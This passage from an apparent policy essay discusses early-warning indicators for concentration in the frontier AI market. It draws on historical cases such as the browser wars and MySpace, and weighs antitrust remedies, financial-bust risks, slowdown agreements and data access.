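Frequent checks can also produce more false alarms. If an indicator has a 20% chance of a false alarm at each quarterly check, independent of the other checks, it has a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly chance at 20%, the chance at each check would have to be about 5%.

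The 5% starting chance is a guess, and people who disagree about it will interpret the same alarm differently. If the starting chance is 1%, a single alarm is real only 4% of the time, and if it is 20%, the alarm is real half the time. An authority should therefore publish its starting estimate too. With the original numbers, a year without an alarm lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 1.3%.

### Testing the indicators on past markets

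The 80% and 20% are invented because nobody has measured such rates for AI. Past markets can at least show which kinds of measure changed early enough to give warning.

The browser market of the 1990s is the best documented, because a court compelled Microsoft to disclose its internal data. According to the trial judge's findings of fact (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006), Netscape's Navigator had over 80% of browser use in January 1996 and Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 5%. In November 1997 Navigator still led, 55% to 36%. But among people who started using a browser in the second half of that year, 57% used Internet Explorer and only 39% used Navigator.

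Internet Explorer's share of new use rose before its share of total use. In data from AdKnowledge, an advertising company, it did not draw level with Netscape until August 1998, so anyone with Microsoft's figures at the end of 1997 would have had about eight months' warning. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Microsoft itself used share of new use to forecast total share. In a February 1998 model, it assumed that Internet Explorer would win 70% to 75% of new home connections and projected a total share of 59% to 67% for the 2001 financial year.

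When a product's market share grows faster than its quality can explain, that is a reason to examine its distribution contracts. Internet Explorer's growth accelerated months before Microsoft released the first version to win many product reviews against Navigator. The judge concluded that better quality could not explain the dramatic rise, and attributed much of it to Microsoft's deals with computer makers and internet providers.

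Anyone relying on a different data source could have missed the change. AdKnowledge's data showed Navigator's share falling from 75% to 56% between the first and third quarters of 1997, while a survey commissioned by Microsoft showed it steady at 55% or 56%. The judge gave no weight to Microsoft's conclusions from the survey, partly because many respondents had misunderstood its questions. An authority that used surveys to fill the gaps in data on AI models, as Thomas recommends, would need to test its questions carefully.

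The clearest false alarm was about MySpace. It was the world's largest social network from 2005 to 2008, with 115 million users in April 2008, according to *Tipping*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera. TechNewsWorld ran an opinion piece titled *MySpace Is a Natural Monopoly*. In 2007 a Guardian columnist asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly and did not list Facebook among the possible successors, according to Boing Boing's *Facebook deathwatch* (2018).

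Silicon Republic's *MySpace scrabbles to hold top position* reported that Facebook's share of visits had risen from 10.59% to 16.03% in a year. MySpace's members still visited more often and stayed longer than its competitors' members. Growth in share was therefore a better indicator of the eventual winner than total share or time on the site. If total visits grew by 20% that year, Facebook took about 43% of the increase. Its growth did not prove that it would win. A contemporary post on the writer Om Malik's website argued that nobody could predict the next hit and that investors could only wait for an inflection point in usage data.

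Google's rise in search and the shrinking number of chip makers are weaker tests. In 2024 an American court found that Google handled 80% of US searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, the year the government sued. Google's total share pointed to a monopoly more than a decade before the lawsuit, but by 2009 it was probably too late to keep the market from tipping.

About two dozen companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do. Measures of switching would have missed this decline, because companies dropped out as each generation cost more. A chip maker can keep selling older chips for years after it stops developing the next generation, so the number of companies committed to that generation falls before market shares do. The equivalent for AI is the number of developers preparing a frontier-scale training run.

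Changes in revenue can serve as a similar test for AI. Anthropic began 2026 with 30% of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, but took about 75% of the growth up to August. From August to the latest figures, it took about 62% of the growth, the same as its share of the total, which suggests that its share had stopped rising. But if the period starts at the end of September, Anthropic took all the growth. An alarm therefore needs a fixed period as well as a fixed threshold, and OpenAI's large revenue correction is a reason not to use a single month.

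The warning would also be shorter for AI than it was for browsers. If *n* is the fraction of current use that is new, then

total share now = (1 − *n*) × old total share + *n* × share of new use.

The two companies' combined revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months, so the new share of current revenue, *n*, is about 71%. At that pace, measures based on total revenue catch up almost immediately with those based on new business alone.

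### Leaders that fell

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett (2026) argues that authorities should not act on such signals yet. He compares early enforcement to punishing crimes before anyone commits them. Strong market positions can disappear quickly, as Palm's and BlackBerry's did. Nokia's Symbian system fell from 37% of the mobile market in early 2009 to 4% five years later, after Google released Android.

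Barnett gives several reasons to doubt that the AI market is tipping toward one company. Free open-weight models put pressure on companies that charge, specialized models leave room for many suppliers, and OpenAI and Microsoft faced large, well-funded rivals. Since December 2025, when his information ends, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, so an authority that had acted against OpenAI as the inevitable winner would have picked the wrong company.

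But a list of fallen leaders can't show how often leaders fall. A list of companies that stayed on top, such as Google in search and Microsoft in PC operating systems, would suggest that leaders rarely fall. A leader's fall also doesn't necessarily make a market less concentrated, so an alarm can be correct about the market even if it was wrong about the company. Facebook replaced MySpace, and Android became far more dominant than Symbian had been.

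Concentration can also rise for a while and then fall by itself. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, model industries that use AI. Large companies adopt AI first and gain market share, then smaller adopters enter and take back some of that share. The model doesn't cover AI developers, but in the industries it does cover, an alarm based only on the first phase would be a false alarm.

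These cases are too few and too famous to produce reliable error rates. An authority could build its own record by publishing each alarm and later reporting how it turned out, much as cep's *Competition in Generative AI* revisits the think tank's warnings from March 2024.

### Acting early or acting late

Oxera describes two mistakes an authority can make. It can intervene in a market that was never going to tip, which burdens companies needlessly and may discourage innovation. Or it can fail to intervene in a market that does tip, after which rivals may have disappeared before a case ends. Some antitrust cases take over seven years to reach a decision. With the same information, an authority can make one mistake less often only by making the other more often.

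If the chance of real danger is 17%, as in the arithmetic above, acting is worthwhile when failing to act in a real case would do at least 4.75 times as much harm as acting needlessly. At 46%, the required ratio is only about 1.2. One alarm can therefore justify a measure that imposes little burden and is easy to withdraw, such as a demand for data, but a break-up would need much stronger evidence.

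Oxera also distinguishes tipping from entrenchment. When film studios and electronics companies settled on Blu-ray discs in 2008, customers gained because they no longer had to choose between two formats with different films. A market that has tipped can stay open to challengers if many new users are arriving, if users' preferences change together, or if each user cares only about what a small group of others use.

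By the first two of these tests, AI looks fairly open in 2026. Revenue is growing very fast, and many businesses wanted coding agents at about the same time, which probably helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI. But none of these conditions reduces the cost of training a frontier model. The European Commission's guidelines of September 2026 define "winner-takes-all" dynamics more broadly, including economies of scale and switching costs as well as network effects (quoted in Hovenkamp 2026, *When Are Internet Platforms “Winner Take All”?*). Hovenkamp doubts that most digital platforms fit this description.

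Some measures are worth taking before an alarm goes off. Gahntz recommends interoperability, cheaper switching between cloud providers, careful use of public procurement and conditions on public AI spending, because they would help in all or most of his four scenarios. An authority that adopted them would lose little if the market turned out never to have been in danger.

### How long each response takes

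An alarm has to come early enough for the response to take effect. A lead that grows by 10% a quarter would be about a fifth larger after six months, about four fifths larger after 19 months and about 14 times as large after seven years. Diminishing returns would probably stop this growth well before seven years, but a remedy that seemed adequate when the case began could still be far too weak by the end.

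The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Response | Time to take effect | Use after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exclusive contracts | Months, if the law already exists | Small, because customers stay without a contract |
| Merger control | Months, before a deal closes | Stops the leader from buying its remaining rivals |
| Interoperability | One to two years | Good while some rivals survive |
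| Data sharing | One to several years | Good against a data loop, little against a compute loop |
| Public compute | Months to rent, years to build | Good, but at a rising cost |
| Separation | Up to a decade | Possible, but slow and disruptive |

Limits on contracts can be imposed quickly. The German court banned ImmoScout's discount less than four months after the tipping law took effect. The European Commission needed about 13 months to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under its digital rules. The companies have six more months to comply, which makes 19 months in all, and a new law would take longer.

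Merger control works only on deals that reach an authority in time. The OECD study *Competition in the age of AI* reports that incumbents frequently acquire AI start-ups. In March 2024, Microsoft gained most of the developer Inflection AI's staff through employment and licensing agreements instead of an ordinary purchase. Barnett notes that investigations of the deal led to no enforcement. An alarm for mergers should therefore also cover licences and group hiring.

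Data sharing prevents tipping in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, but after a market has tipped, sharing helps only if someone is still willing to compete. Even with the data, a newcomer would have to match the leader's quality and find customers.

Public compute could let that newcomer train a model. Google pays SpaceX $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At that price, as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $69 billion a year. If the leader's compute doubled before the government acted, matching it at the same price would cost twice as much. Reversal can therefore come to cost more than a government would be willing to pay, even if the chips remain available.

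Separation can mean splitting a company or only making it sell its shares in another. American Telephone and Telegraph broke up in 1984, a decade after the government sued. A sale of shares could be much faster. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that authorities should make companies unwind the stakes that tie cloud providers to developers. That would restore some of the developers' independence, but any that still needed outside money would have to find another investor.

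If prevention fails, an authority can still limit what the winner does. Hovenkamp writes that the traditional approach to a natural monopoly is to accept a single company and regulate its prices. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes a similar duty for AI developers, who could not unfairly give worse prices, speed or service to applications that compete with their own. This would work after the threshold because it does not require a rival developer, but it would leave the leader in control of the technology.

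### A financial bust

Some events could concentrate the industry within weeks, too fast for any quarterly indicator to detect. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that after a bust like the one in American railroads, dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first.

Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* explains why such a bust might spread. In March 2026, eight American technology companies made up 36% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, compared with 15% for the eight largest at the peak of the dot-com boom. Six of today's eight develop language models or supply companies that do. The report also warns that weak disclosure hides the industry's debts.

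Its doubts about the technology and the revenue it could earn look weaker now, since Anthropic's annualized revenue rose ninefold in ten months of 2026. But useful technology can still be financed with too much debt. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases equal about 11 years of revenue at its October rate. If growth stalled, that burden could force a leading company to become a seller.

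A crash could also spread ownership more widely. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom to the telecoms industry's overbuilding of fibre in the late 1990s, and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds might buy assets cheaply. New developers would gain if these buyers acquired data centres and rented them to anyone. But if Google bought a struggling rival, concentration would increase. Transferring all of OpenAI's compute to Google DeepMind, for example, would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) among the five leading developers by about 1,465 points, using the December 2025 estimates.

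If a developer were failing, the companies would argue that it needed a buyer immediately, and an authority would have little time to think. The authority should decide beforehand which buyers it would prefer for the developer's chips, staff and models, and whether it would allow them to be sold separately to different buyers. It should also track how many months of cash each developer has and when its debts fall due.

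A bailout would need similar preparation. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the suggestion after public anger. The Open Markets Institute opposes any bailout. If a government gave one anyway, it could require the company to open its data centres to competitors, but that condition would be hard to impose after the money had been paid.

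### A coordinated slowdown or a licence

The leading developers argue for a slowdown because safety research and regulation need time, and because no company can safely stop alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. In November he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers want an exemption from antitrust law because an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce can break it.

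Critics fear that AI companies would use an exemption to protect themselves. Critics cited by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, say a slowdown could strengthen the largest companies just as many others are trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

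The effect depends on who has to wait. If only the leader has to wait two and a half months, a follower that was five months behind halves its lag. If every developer has to wait that long on reaching the same level of capability, the follower's lag returns to five months after its own wait. In both cases, the leader can keep selling its current model while it waits and save the revenue for compute.

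A licence has a different effect because much of its cost is fixed. A compliance bill of $50 million would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. A rule that applied only to training runs near the frontier would exempt most small companies, but not those about to catch up. Governments could also change the ranking directly by delaying one developer's model and not another's.

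A government that considered the danger serious might still reasonably accept more concentration for a year in exchange for a slowdown. It could limit the damage by attending the talks, publishing what the companies agree to, and banning any discussion of prices, customers or chip purchases. If the agreement had an end date, the companies would have to make their case again to extend it.

### Missing data, and who could demand them

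The most useful indicators depend on figures that companies keep private. These include how much compute goes to research, how capable unreleased models are, how much customers spend with each supplier, and how soon a cloud company could end a contract.

Competition authorities could get most of the commercial figures. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to provide information for a study without first accusing them of wrongdoing, as it did for its report on cloud partnerships. That report came out a year after the orders, so a single study is too slow for an alarm. A standing order for the same ten or twenty figures every quarter would be faster and let the authority compare them over time. The British and European authorities could make similar demands during their investigations.

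Stock-market disclosure rules also help. Anthropic's filing for its share sale revealed purchase commitments and quarterly losses that outsiders could not have calculated. But these rules exist to inform investors, so they may never require a company to say how it divides its chips between research and serving customers.

Unreleased models are harder to compare. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data was an arrangement with one company, and comparing developers requires running the same tests at all of them. A legislature may have to give a government testing body the power to require them. Testers could then publish the gaps between developers while keeping the scores and any methods secret.

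No Western authority can compel Chinese developers to provide most of these figures. An alarm based only on American companies could go off while a Chinese rival was catching up, or stay silent while a Chinese company pulled ahead. For Chinese developers, the authority would have to rely on public tests and satellite images, and it should assign a higher misfire rate to any alarm that depends on them.
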